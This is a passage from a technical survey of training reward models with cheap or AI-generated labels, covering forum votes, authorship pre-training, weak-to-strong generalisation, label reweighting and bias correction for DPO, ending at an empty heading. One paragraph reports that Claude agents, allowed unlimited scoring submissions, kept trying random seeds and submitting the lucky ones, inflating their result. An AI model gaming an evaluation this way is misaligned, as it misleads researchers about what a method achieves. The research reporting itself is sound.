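The votes helped most when there was least fine-tuning data, especially for the 72B model, whose gain on checkable answers shrank from about 5 points to less than 1 as the fine-tuning data grew. With votes and 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, it did better on these tests than with 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs and no votes. But the two datasets also differ in who labelled them. Trained annotators labelled HelpSteer2, while an AI labelled UltraFeedback, although Wang and colleagues describe all three fine-tuning datasets as human preference data. HelpSteer2 is therefore the clearest test of votes followed by human judgements.

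Fine-tuning can also erase what a reward model learned from the votes. Before fine-tuning, the 72B model scored about 90% on two of the tests with deliberate flaws. After fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, it scored 79.5% and 88.1%, close to the 80.2% and 87.3% of the model that was never trained on the votes. The last dataset a reward model learns from seems to strongly influence its judgements.

Better reward models don't always train better policies, so the most relevant test used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter policy against each of two 72B reward models. Both reward models were fine-tuned on the company's own preference data, but only one had been pre-trained on the votes. The policy trained against the pre-trained one scored higher on all five internal tests, by 7.9 points on programming, 5.0 on following instructions, 4.6 on creative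 writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. Gains on three public benchmarks were smaller. The internal tests followed the method of Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, so they may partly reward a style that the judge scores highly.

### Learning which model wrote an answer

Reward models can be pre-trained on cheap labels that don't indicate which answer is better. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained reward models to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model, a method they called POLAR.

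To make a training example, the researchers took the opening of an ordinary text and picked two language models at random from a pool of 184, which included 78 training checkpoints of a single model. The first model wrote two continuations and the second wrote one. The reward model read one of the first model's continuations as a reference and had to give the other a higher score than the second model's continuation:

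loss = −log σ(r(reference, same author) − r(reference, different author))

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with labels that record which model wrote each text instead of which text is preferred. The labels are always correct because the researchers know which model wrote what, but they contain no information about which text is better.

That information came from 150,000 examples in which company staff ranked three answers to a prompt. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Before this fine-tuning, the 1.8-billion-parameter version matched human preferences 66.3% of the time, about the same as a standard measure of how close an answer is in meaning to the reference (65.5%). Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to 74.0%.

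The finished reward model still needs a reference answer for every prompt. During reinforcement learning, Dou and colleagues used answers from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 as references, and rewarded the policy for answers the reward model judged close to them. To separate the effects of the reference and the pre-training, they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against different versions of the reward model. The table shows the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks.

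| Reward model | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human labels only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human labels and a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human labels, a reference answer and pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training added about 3 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one. Without pre-training, the reward models predicted human preferences nearly as well, so testing them alone would have missed most of this benefit.

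The same policy scored 60.5 when trained against a 72B version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Training against POLAR's 7B model gave a score nearly 3 points higher. But with reference answers, POLAR's model slightly beat WorldPM even without its pre-training, so the comparison doesn't show that authorship is a better cheap label than votes. WorldPM did better without the references in its prompt, probably because nobody had trained it to use them.

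When Dou and colleagues trained the policy to imitate the references directly, its average score stayed at 56.4. Using the references with the reward model therefore helped much more than giving the policy good answers to copy.

### What the different cheap labels teach

Votes alone can teach a reward model something about quality. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench before training on any labels made for judging assistants. But a model trained on votes can also learn whatever else attracts them, such as length. Reverted vandalism is a cruder signal. It mainly teaches a model to tell sound text from damaged text, and seems less likely to teach a preference for one good style over another.

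Authorship has no bias towards popular answers, but it trains the reward model to favour similarity to the reference, including in style. In one of Dou and colleagues' examples, the question was how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", and the reference was a single sentence giving the answer, 3. A reworded sentence with the right answer scored −1.3, and a wrong answer scored −9.9. An answer that spelled out the word, counted the letters and correctly reached 3 scored −6.5, higher than the wrong answer but much lower than the reworded sentence, because it differed more from the reference.

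Askell and colleagues had tried a related signal, keeping the better text from each Reddit pair but replacing the worse one with a language model's imitation. This taught the reward model to prefer human writing to machine writing. After fine-tuning, it did much better on the common-sense test than a model pre-trained on votes and somewhat better on summaries, with mixed results on ethics. But every wrong answer in the common-sense test was machine-written, so the reward model could do well by recognising machine text without judging whether the answer made sense.

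Pre-training a reward model can be expensive even when the labels are free. POLAR's 7B model needed 912 GPUs for about 175 hours of pre-training, or roughly 160,000 GPU-hours, compared with 8 for fine-tuning. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training cost about $320,000, which would buy about 245,000 human-labelled pairs at the $1.30 per pair assumed by Banerjee and colleagues. This estimate excludes the cost of generating the 3.6 trillion tokens of text used in pre-training. The expense is easier to justify if developers can reuse one pre-trained model for many tasks.

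### When Reddit votes were the only labels

Training on Reddit votes left all three of Banerjee and colleagues' base models below their untrained baselines. The votes came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where a comment counts as better than another on the same post if it has a higher score despite being written later. The order matters, since earlier comments have had longer to collect votes.

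The researchers tried to clean the data by using only four question-and-answer communities, including AskEngineers and AskPhilosophy, taking at most one pair of comments from each post, and requiring the winning comment to have more than twice the other's score. The models trained on Reddit votes still did much worse than those trained on HelpSteer3.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest three causes. Reddit votes reflect a comment's humour, visibility and fit with the community as well as its helpfulness. The answers are forum comments, which don't sound like an assistant. And the trained models' answers varied more in length than those of any other models in the study, which suggests the comments were an inconsistent example to follow. Since cleaning the data didn't close the gap, they think the main problem is the votes.

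The votes are weak labels. Wang and colleagues' reward model trained on Reddit matched chatbot users' choices only 55.1% of the time. But it scored 77.0% on RewardBench, so Reddit votes contain some information about which of two assistant answers is better. Labels slightly better than chance should improve a model slowly, and it's less clear why they would make it worse than it was before training.

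The style of the comments explains the decline more easily. Supervised fine-tuning had taught each model to imitate the winning comments, and the judge compared its answers with assistant replies, so sounding like a Reddit user was a disadvantage even when the comment was good. Cleaning the data couldn't fix this, because every remaining example was a Reddit comment. The same imitation could also explain the variation in length.

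Askell and colleagues also trained their models to predict the better forum text, which helped in their case. The difference is that a reward model only outputs a score, so learning to predict forum comments can improve its understanding of them without affecting how an assistant writes. Banerjee and colleagues trained the policy itself on the comments, and the judge saw the policy's answers.

The order of training probably mattered too. In the experiments by Askell and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, later labels could correct what the reward model had learned from the votes, and the UltraFeedback results show how strongly later training can change a reward model. In Banerjee and colleagues' Reddit runs, the votes were the final training signal, so no later training could correct the models' style or what they had learned about which answers are good. Those runs also used much less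 data, at most about 10,000 pairs, but a shortage of pairs can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same number of HelpSteer3 pairs improved.

Two experiments would help separate these causes. The first would fine-tune the Reddit-trained models on HelpSteer3 and compare them with models trained on HelpSteer3 alone, to show whether later human labels can undo the harm from the Reddit training. The second would train a reward model on the same Reddit pairs and use it to score a policy's own answers, which would test the votes without teaching the policy to write like a forum user.

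## Dividing a budget between weak labels and good ones

In the forum-vote experiments, the cheap labels were free and the researchers used the human labels they already had. A developer who pays for both must decide how many of each to buy. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured how the best split changes with the size of the budget. Their models answered yes/no questions with known answers, which gave the researchers a reliable supply of correct labels. They did not train a reward model or a policy.

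### Weak labels first, then good ones

The questions came from standard language tests, such as whether a sentence is a sensible continuation of a passage. A good label was the test's own answer. A weak label came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model fine-tuned on the same test. Mallen and Belrose set the price of a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. The currency is fictitious, since they had in mind expert labels that cost far more than a dollar, so only the ratio matters. (In Banerjee and colleagues' estimates of real prices, it was more than 60 to 1.)

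The researchers gave Llama-3 8B a new output layer, or head, with random starting values, so that it produced a yes/no score instead of the next word. They fine-tuned it on the weak labels and then on the good ones. The two stages used different questions, so the good labels did not correct the weak ones.

In each stage, the researchers also set aside some of the labels to decide when to stop, and counted these towards the budget. They checked the model on them at least every 50 steps, stopped after four checks in a row without a clear improvement, and kept the best version.

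Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64. A combination worked best from $256 to just below $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best from $1,024 up. The table shows the highest accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tests. The second column gives the best mix for the plain procedure, and the last two columns show variants of that procedure.

| Budget | Weak share of labels | Plain procedure | Two examples in the prompt | Good labels for uncertain cases |
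|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% | 87% |

With a budget of $257, buying nine weak labels for every good one reached 77%, which was better than buying only weak labels (2,570) or only good ones (257). Weak labels cost $0.10 each and good ones $1, so the mix contained about 1,220 weak labels and 135 good ones, with slightly under half of the money going to the weak ones. With $4,097, the best choice was to buy 4,097 good labels and no weak ones, which reached 87%.

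The 30% share of weak labels at $1,025 departs only slightly from the rule that large budgets should go entirely on good labels, because the weak ones take $42 of the money. Ten labels in that ratio cost $7.30, so the budget buys about 420 weak labels and 980 good ones. The exact split also matters little at this budget, since the variant in the last column reached the same 82% with 90% weak labels.

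These budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak labeller. At $1 each, those labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The results therefore apply only to a developer who already has a cheap source of labels.

### Why the best mix shifts

When money is short, the number of labels is the main constraint. Sixty-four good labels, some of them set aside for checking, are too few to train the model properly, while 640 mostly correct labels move it in the right direction. Mallen and Belrose explain the shift toward good labels at larger budgets by diminishing returns. After enough weak labels, the model has learned most of what it can from them, and spending the next dollar on a good label helps more. With a large enough budget, the model can be trained on good labels alone.

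Random errors alone would not produce this pattern. If errors are random, a label that is right with probability a is worth about (2a − 1)² good labels. Weak labels that are right 70% of the time are then worth 0.16 good labels each, so the ten that $1 buys are worth 1.6. By this rough rule, weak labels would be the better buy at every budget, because neither their price nor their accuracy changes. The most likely reason they stop being the better buy is that many of their errors are systematic, so training on more of them only reinforces the same mistakes.

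Cheaper weak labels helped only on small budgets. In one variant of the procedure, cutting their price from ten cents to one cent raised the best accuracy from 59% to 69% with a $17 budget and from 69% to 75% with a $65 budget, but made no difference at $257 or above. Weak labels from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were better and worked better on their own, so there was less to gain from adding good labels.

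Larger models needed fewer labels of any kind. On questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, 1,024 good labels did not reliably draw out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 drew out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. Mallen and Belrose think a large model has already learned the answers in pretraining and the labels mainly show it what task to do, which they call elicitation. But GPT-4o-mini also kept its original output layer and had already gone through further training at OpenAI, so its size may not be the only reason it needed so few. These are all old models, and a model from late 2026 would probably need very few good labels for questions like these.

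If labels mostly show the model what the task is, examples in a prompt should partly do the same. Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples before every question in training and testing. Accuracy rose by up to 5 points, with the largest gain at a budget of $65. Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the labels used for fine-tuning, but hardly at all on the quality of those in the prompt. Without fine-tuning, examples in the prompt gave only 58% accuracy.

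They also tried buying good labels only for the questions on which the model's probability was closest to 50% after the weak stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, but results varied by about 2 points between runs, and it didn't help at the other budgets. The method also forces the developer to wait for labellers in the middle of training, and it skips questions on which the weak labels have made the model confidently wrong, where a good label might correct the most.

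### Why a model can beat the labels it learned from

A model trained on weak labels can often become more accurate than the labels, which makes weak labels much more useful. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. The student was almost always more accurate than the small model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

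To measure it, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave the highest accuracy they could expect from it, and calculated

gap recovered = (student − weak labeller) / (ceiling − weak labeller)

If the weak labeller scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the labeller and the ceiling. On 22 language tests, with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half of it. On the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of it, and almost never more than 20%.

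Burns and colleagues suggest that the student already understands the task well from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate the right concept. Generalisation fails when the student instead learns to predict the labeller's grades. When the student was much larger than the labeller, its accuracy on the reward-modelling data often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data.

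Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap on that data. On the language tests, it would have recovered about 10 points more than stopping by agreement with held-out weak labels. But finding the best moment requires correct labels. Mallen and Belrose also used weak labels to decide when to stop the weak stage, so it could have run past the best moment without their being able to tell.

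In a simplified experiment, Burns and colleagues tested how the kind of label error affects students by training them on two equally accurate sets of labels. In one set the errors were random, and the students became substantially more accurate than the labels. The other set came from a labeller that used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle copy every mistake. Students trained on this set barely improved on the labeller.

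In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question giving the weak labeller's verdict. This made copying the labeller trivial, and students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with about 20% on the original questions.

Their main remedy was an extra term in the loss that strengthens the student's own confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. It slightly hurt smaller students, and Mallen and Belrose found no benefit from a version of it with Llama-3 8B. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), also warns against training too long on weak labels, and adds that the student's accuracy depends on the weak labeller's calibration as well as its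 accuracy.

### Weak-to-strong reward models on newer preference data

Predicting which of two answers people prefer is still hard to do with weak labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to label pairs of chat answers, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on those labels. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods. The best recovered 23% of the gap between the small model's performance and that of the larger model trained on correct labels.

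A team of Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%. That figure is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some kept trying random seeds and submitting the lucky ones. One of their simpler methods, which recovered 68%, trained first on the half of the labels that the weak model was most confident about and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own preference data, it improved accuracy by half a point, which was within the noise.

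The share of the gap recovered can also mislead when the gap is small. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using six datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. The students beat their labellers in 9 of 12 cases. But the results imply that even with the datasets' own labels, the large models were at most about 5 points more accurate than the small ones, and less than 1 point more accurate in several cases. With a gap that small, a student can appear to recover several times the gap, or to lose as much.

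Le and colleagues emphasise that these reward models did worse on datasets they had not been trained on. On average, the students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling there, compared with 1.0 on their own dataset. Weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, as reward models trained on the original labels also did badly on unfamiliar datasets. Paying for better labels on the same pairs would therefore have reduced the shortfall only slightly.

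Training less on the weak labels helped. For a Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early raised its lead over the weak labeller from 1.7 to 2.5 points on that dataset and from 1.5 to 3.8 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Penalising changes to the model's internal representations helped more, raising the leads to 3.6 and 8.2 points.

Some developers now use the two-stage order for reward models. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) trained a reward model for generated music on automatically labelled pairs, then fine-tuned it on 6,647 human-labelled examples. In the first stage, the researchers softened the labels to keep the model from becoming too confident in noisy ones, much as Bai and colleagues clamped AI labels in *Constitutional AI*.

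### Spending the good labels on the labeller

A developer can also use the good labels to train the weak labeller, then train the policy only on the weak labeller's labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) did this with a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The probe was trained on 500 human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then labelled the pairs used to train policies with DPO. These policies did better than policies trained directly on 500 human labels, but training directly on human labels became better somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels. Mallen and Belrose studied very different tasks, but their best mix became almost entirely good labels at a similar number, about 1,000.

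Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, report a much larger advantage for weak labels. They trained models with 125 million or 0.5 billion parameters on 30% of a dataset's human labels and had them label the remaining pairs. These tiny labellers matched the human choice on only 63% to 69% of Anthropic's pairs. The researchers then trained larger policies with DPO, giving each pair a weight based on the labeller's confidence:

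weight = 2 × (σ(s_chosen − s_rejected) − 0.5)

Here s is the labeller's score for an answer. A pair labelled with 95% confidence gets a weight of 0.9, and one labelled with 55% confidence gets 0.1.

Policies trained this way beat policies trained on all the human labels in seven of eight comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score was 70.6% with this method and 65.1% with all the human labels. The score is the share of test prompts on which a separate reward model rated the policy's answer above that of a pre-DPO baseline. The weighted method also did better on average when GPT-4 judged the answers, but no people judged them, and most results came from a single run.

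The result may depend more on which pairs were used than on who labelled them. Without weights, weak labels did only about as well as human labels on the same pairs, scoring 66.7% against 65.7% for a small OPT model. Using only the 30% of pairs on which the weak labeller was most confident raised the weak-label score to 70.0%. If a tiny model is confident about a pair, the difference between the answers is probably obvious, and such pairs might be the most useful whoever labels them. Applying the same weights to human labels would test this, but Afzali and colleagues didn't try it.

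Confidence weights also can't correct a labeller that has learned the wrong priorities. When 80% of the labeller's training pairs were about helpfulness and 20% about harmlessness, the policy scored 4.4 points lower on harmlessness than with an even split.

### From fixed examples to a policy's own answers

Mallen and Belrose's budget ranges come from yes/no classification, and nobody optimised a policy against their trained models. A reward model's task is harder because it must also score the unusual answers that reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards. The best split for a reward model could therefore include more good labels than the table suggests, or good labels collected on the policy's own answers.

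Afzali and colleagues' last experiments give some evidence of the danger. They let a 3-billion-parameter policy write new answers throughout training and used the weak labeller to choose between them. On Anthropic's data, the policy scored 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when an existing reward model made the choices. On summaries, the scores were 46.2% and 66.9%, and the policy trained with the weak labeller did worse than it had before DPO. The weak labeller and the existing reward model were both built on models with 0.5 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the policy's new answers, which looked quite different from the fixed set of other models' answers that the weak labeller had learned from.

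## Correcting AI labels with a small human-labelled set

Mallen and Belrose used their good labels for a second round of training. Researchers can also use a small set of human labels to check which AI labels help a model and how far off the AI labels are on average. One method uses this check to weight each training pair. Another measures the average error that the AI labels add to the training loss and subtracts it.

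### Learning how much each pair should count

In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs from Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They weighted each pair's Bradley–Terry loss and learned the weights from a small trusted set of pairs, the target set.

Every weight starts at 1. The researchers train the reward model for part of a run and measure its loss on the target set. They then compute how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more, a derivative called a metagradient. This takes a lot of computation because a pair's weight changes the model's parameters at one step, which changes every later step, so the calculation has to go back through all of them. If counting a pair more would have raised the target loss, the researchers lower its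 weight, though never below zero. If it would have lowered the loss, they raise the weight. With a derivative of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 1 falls to 0.97.

Training then continues with the new weights. After each run, the reward model restarts from its original parameters but keeps the weights. In most of their listed settings, Driss and colleagues updated the weights ten times per run and made up to ten runs. A shortcut that goes back through only one training step at a time takes less computation but worked much worse.

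The weights can overfit to the target pairs, even though those pairs never enter the reward model's loss, because there is one weight for every training pair. With 155,577 training pairs and a target set of 3,000, the first few updates improved the loss on new pairs, but later ones made it worse. The researchers used another 100 pairs to decide when to stop.

A rule can also compute each weight from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text of the prompt and answers. This rule has only 4,609 adjustable numbers and worked about as well. When learned on about 50,000 pairs, it also improved training on a larger set made up mostly of new pairs. Weights learned with a reward model of 0.5 billion parameters helped models of up to 7 billion, so a developer can save compute by learning the weights on a small model.

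Zhang, Zhang and colleagues learned weights for preference data in an earlier paper, *DORM*. They started from weights based on a model's uncertainty and on disagreement between predictions, then adjusted them to improve the reward model's performance on validation data.

### Gemini's labels with and without weights

To get AI labels, Driss and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to pick the better answer in each Arena pair. Its picks matched the users' votes 68.1% of the time. The other 32% are not all mistakes, because two users would often disagree too.

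The researchers then trained reward models on 45,000 pairs with users' votes, on 110,000 other pairs with Gemini's labels, or on both. The target set was 3,000 votes on difficult, specialised prompts, and the test set was 547 more votes of the same kind.

Without weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss. Gemini's labels alone did badly. Pooling the two sets improved on Gemini's labels but not on the human ones, and mixing had similarly failed for Banerjee and colleagues. With weights, the loss from Gemini's labels was much closer to the loss from human labels, and combining the two sets gave the lowest loss.

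The weighted models had an extra advantage, because only they were trained using the 3,000 target votes. This can't explain why the weighted combination beat the weighted human labels, since both used the same target set. But with only 547 test pairs, a small difference could be due to chance. Driss and colleagues also did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from finding Gemini's mistakes. A pair can get a high weight because its label is right or because its topic resembles those in the target set. Weighting helped considerably even when people had given every label. On a target set of mathematics, science and programming pairs, a reward model trained on all 155,577 votes without weights had a test loss of 0.663. A model that gives both answers the same score has a loss of log 2 = 0.693, so the unweighted training had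 produced a model that had learned almost nothing about these subjects. Weighting reduced the loss to 0.557.

There is better evidence that weights can detect bad labels as such. The researchers added 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or people trying to manipulate the results. The weights on these votes fell during training, and in almost every mixture, weighting undid the damage the votes had caused.

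The weights can also be tuned for a target other than a loss on pairs. In one experiment, the target was how well the reward model's average scores matched users' ranking of the chatbots that had written the answers. The correlation with the users' ranking was 0.541 without weights, 0.565 with weights tuned for the ordinary loss, and 0.625 with weights tuned for the ranking itself. The ranking was more useful for weighting the training data than for training the reward model directly, which gave a correlation of only 0.325.

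### Trusted labels as training data or as a target

Driss and colleagues compared training on a small set of trusted labels with using them as a target set for setting weights. They took 33,000 Arena pairs and up to 6,796 of the mathematics, science and programming pairs. They trained on all the specialised pairs, used them all as the target set, or used 250 as the target set and trained on the rest. The split gave the lowest test loss at every number of specialised pairs tested. A developer with a few thousand such pairs would therefore have done better to hold back 250 for setting weights than to train on them all.

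The researchers present this as an improvement on fine-tuning, in which a reward model trains on the general data first and the trusted data second. However, they describe the comparison runs only as "ordinary training" on the specialised pairs, which could mean that those pairs were mixed with the general ones. The general pairs also had human labels. For both reasons, the experiment is only indirect evidence about two-stage training that starts with AI labels.

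### How fine-tuning can leave a bias behind

Driss and colleagues make a more direct case with a theorem. Suppose that an answer's true score is its correctness, c. An AI labeller gives the right score to half of the answers. In the other half, it adds 1 point to answers that are longer than average and subtracts 1 point from shorter ones. A linear model fitted to a large number of these scores learns

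score = c + 0.40 × length

where length is in standard deviations from the average. The best-fitting slope for length is 0.80 on the affected half and 0 on the other half, which averages to 0.40.

The developer then fine-tunes the model on ten correct labels. If correctness and length were the model's only features, this would be enough to remove the bias. But the model in the theorem also has a huge number of weak, irrelevant features. It can fit the ten labels perfectly by making tiny changes to all of these, which leaves less reason to change the slope for length. Fine-tuning multiplies the bias by roughly

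λ / (λ + number of correct labels)

where λ is the combined strength of the weak features. With λ = 10 and ten labels, the slope falls from 0.40 to about 0.20. An answer two standard deviations longer than average would still score 0.4 points too high.

In the theorem, reweighting fits a separate model to each possible subset of the AI labels of a given size, then keeps the model with the smallest error on the same ten correct labels. Models fitted to unaffected answers do well because their slope for length is near zero. Even with so many subsets to search, a model is unlikely to fit the ten labels by luck, because its predictions depend almost entirely on its slopes for correctness and length, and it can only do well if both are nearly right. As the number of AI labels grows, the chosen model's expected error goes to zero, even though there are still only ten correct labels.

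The theorem needs strong assumptions. The model is a linear regression with normally distributed features, half of the AI labels are exactly right, and the subset contains less than half of them. The number of correct labels also stays fixed. With 100 correct labels in the example above, fine-tuning would cut the slope to about 0.04, and reweighting would have only a small advantage. The search over subsets is impossible in practice, since there are more than 10²⁸ ways to choose 40 labels out of 100. The real method adjusts the weights by following gradients, which is not guaranteed to find the best ones.

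The theorem wouldn't cover a judge that rewarded length in every answer, because no subset of its labels would be clean. Reweighting might still help, perhaps by favouring pairs of similar length, but it can only remove a wrong label's influence, not reverse the label.

### Subtracting the measured bias

Suppose an LLM judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People also grade a random sample of 200 of these answers and accept 70%, while the judge accepts 78% of the same sample. The judge's acceptance rate seems to be 8 points too high, so a better estimate for the full set is 72%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, doesn't require knowing why the judge is wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature on using it to evaluate AI systems.

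Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, applied the same idea to DPO. The developer would like to know the policy's average loss under human labels on a large set of pairs, but has only AI labels for them. On a smaller set that has both kinds of label, the developer can compute the loss twice. The difference is an estimate of how much the AI labels distort the loss, so

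corrected loss = AI-label loss on the large set − (AI-label loss on the small set − human-label loss on the small set)

If the AI-label loss is 0.60 on the large set and 0.58 on the small set, and the human-label loss on the small set is 0.66, the corrected loss is

0.60 − (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.68

The AI labels had made the policy look closer to people's preferences than it was.

Adding a constant 0.08 to the loss would not affect training, but the size of the correction depends on the policy. On a pair where the human and AI labels agree, the two losses cancel. On a pair where they disagree, let m be the policy's margin in favour of the AI's choice, meaning the difference between the two answers' implied rewards. The human-label loss minus the AI-label loss is then

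−log σ(−m) + log σ(m) = m

With m = 0.8, the losses are 1.17 and 0.37, and the difference is 0.8. Minimising the corrected loss therefore pushes m down, towards the human's choice.

The correction keeps falling at the same rate however extreme the margin becomes, whereas the ordinary DPO loss flattens out once the policy is confident in the recorded choice. A flexible policy could therefore keep lowering the corrected loss by exaggerating its preferences on a handful of pairs. Xia and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that rewards are bounded. In practice, the developer has to rely on the KL penalty and on not training for too long.

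The correction also treats the human labels as the truth. If the people who labelled the small set overrated confident answers, the corrected policy will learn to write them.

### When the human labels are on different answers

The subtraction works only if the small set resembles the large one, because a judge's bias may differ between kinds of answers. Often the sets don't match, as in Banerjee and colleagues' study, where the two sets of answers came from different sources.

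Xia and colleagues deal with this by giving each human-labelled pair a weight in the correction:

weight = (p_AI(y₁) / p_human(y₁)) × (p_AI(y₂) / p_human(y₂))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, p_AI is the probability that the source of the AI-labelled answers would write a given answer, and p_human is the same probability for the source of the human-labelled answers. If the AI-labelled source is three times as likely as the human-labelled source to write the first answer and half as likely to write the second, the weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Pairs that most resemble those in the large set therefore get the most weight.

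For long answers, these ratios can become extreme. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under one source than the other, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. A few pairs could then dominate the correction. The theory assumes that the ratios are well behaved, and a developer who doesn't know how the human-labelled answers were produced also has to estimate the ratios. Xia and colleagues' DPO experiments don't test this part of the method, because their human-labelled pairs were a random sample of the AI-labelled ones, so every true weight was 1.

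### What the error bound says about human labels

Xia and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the trained policy's expected reward can fall short of the best possible policy's. Apart from factors that depend on the KL penalty and on how small the probabilities can get, the shortfall is at most of the order of

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of AI-labelled pairs, n is the number of human-labelled pairs, d is the share of pairs on which the AI and human labels disagree, and v measures how complex the policies are. The first term is small when there are many AI labels. The third disappears when both sets of answers come from the same known source.

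The second term shrinks as the AI judge agrees with people more often. Without AI labels, the matching term would be √(v/n). If the AI disagrees with people on 25% of pairs, the term becomes √(v/(4n)), the same as having four times as many human labels. With 10% disagreement, it would be the same as having ten times as many.

This result is better read as showing only that the correction needs fewer human labels when the judge agrees with people more often. It doesn't mean that a developer can buy a quarter as many human labels, because the bound leaves out constants and is loose for poor judges. For example, a judge that tossed a coin would disagree with people half the time, so by the same reasoning it would double the value of every human label, even though its labels contain no information.

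### Tests with flipped labels

In the first experiment, a small language model with 125 million parameters learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers generated pairs of continuations and had GPT-4o-mini choose the better one, so the "human" labels came from a model. To imitate AI labels, they flipped 40% of these choices at random. They also kept the original label for a random 20% of the pairs, so those pairs had both a "human" label and an imitated AI label.

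The uncorrected policy was trained on all the labels with ordinary DPO, which treats them all as equally reliable. A third policy was trained on the true label for every pair. A separate sentiment classifier compared each policy's continuations with those of the starting policy.

The researchers ran similar tests on summaries and dialogue, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and human labels. For the last row of the table, two language models of different sizes supplied the labels, so the errors were not random flips. Outside the sentiment task, language models compared the policies' answers with reference answers from the datasets.

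| Task and source of wrong labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI labeller | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

On reviews, the correction recovered 77% of the gap between the uncorrected policy and the one trained on all true labels, and on summaries and dialogue it recovered about 90%. But the method is meant to correct systematic bias, and random flips contain none. Random flips weaken preferences without reversing them, so the uncorrected policies may have done worse mainly because they moved too little from their starting point. If so, a weaker KL penalty might have recovered some of the difference without any human labels.

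Xia and colleagues compared their method only with training on the mixture and on the full set of true labels. They left out a more basic comparison, training on the restored pairs alone, which might have worked nearly as well as the correction. As a rough rule, a label with accuracy a is worth (2a − 1)² true labels, so a label that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04. Out of every 100 pairs, the 80 with only a noisy label are then worth about three true labels, and the 20 restored ones are worth 20.

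The experiment with the weak labeller is more informative. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters supplied the AI labels, and one with 30 billion stood in for the human labellers. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The correction recovered 60% of the gap, less than in the other dialogue test. Because the larger model also judged the final answers, the experiment shows that the method can move a policy towards the preferences of whoever labelled the small set, but not that people would prefer the resulting answers.

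### Tests with human labels and real AI labellers

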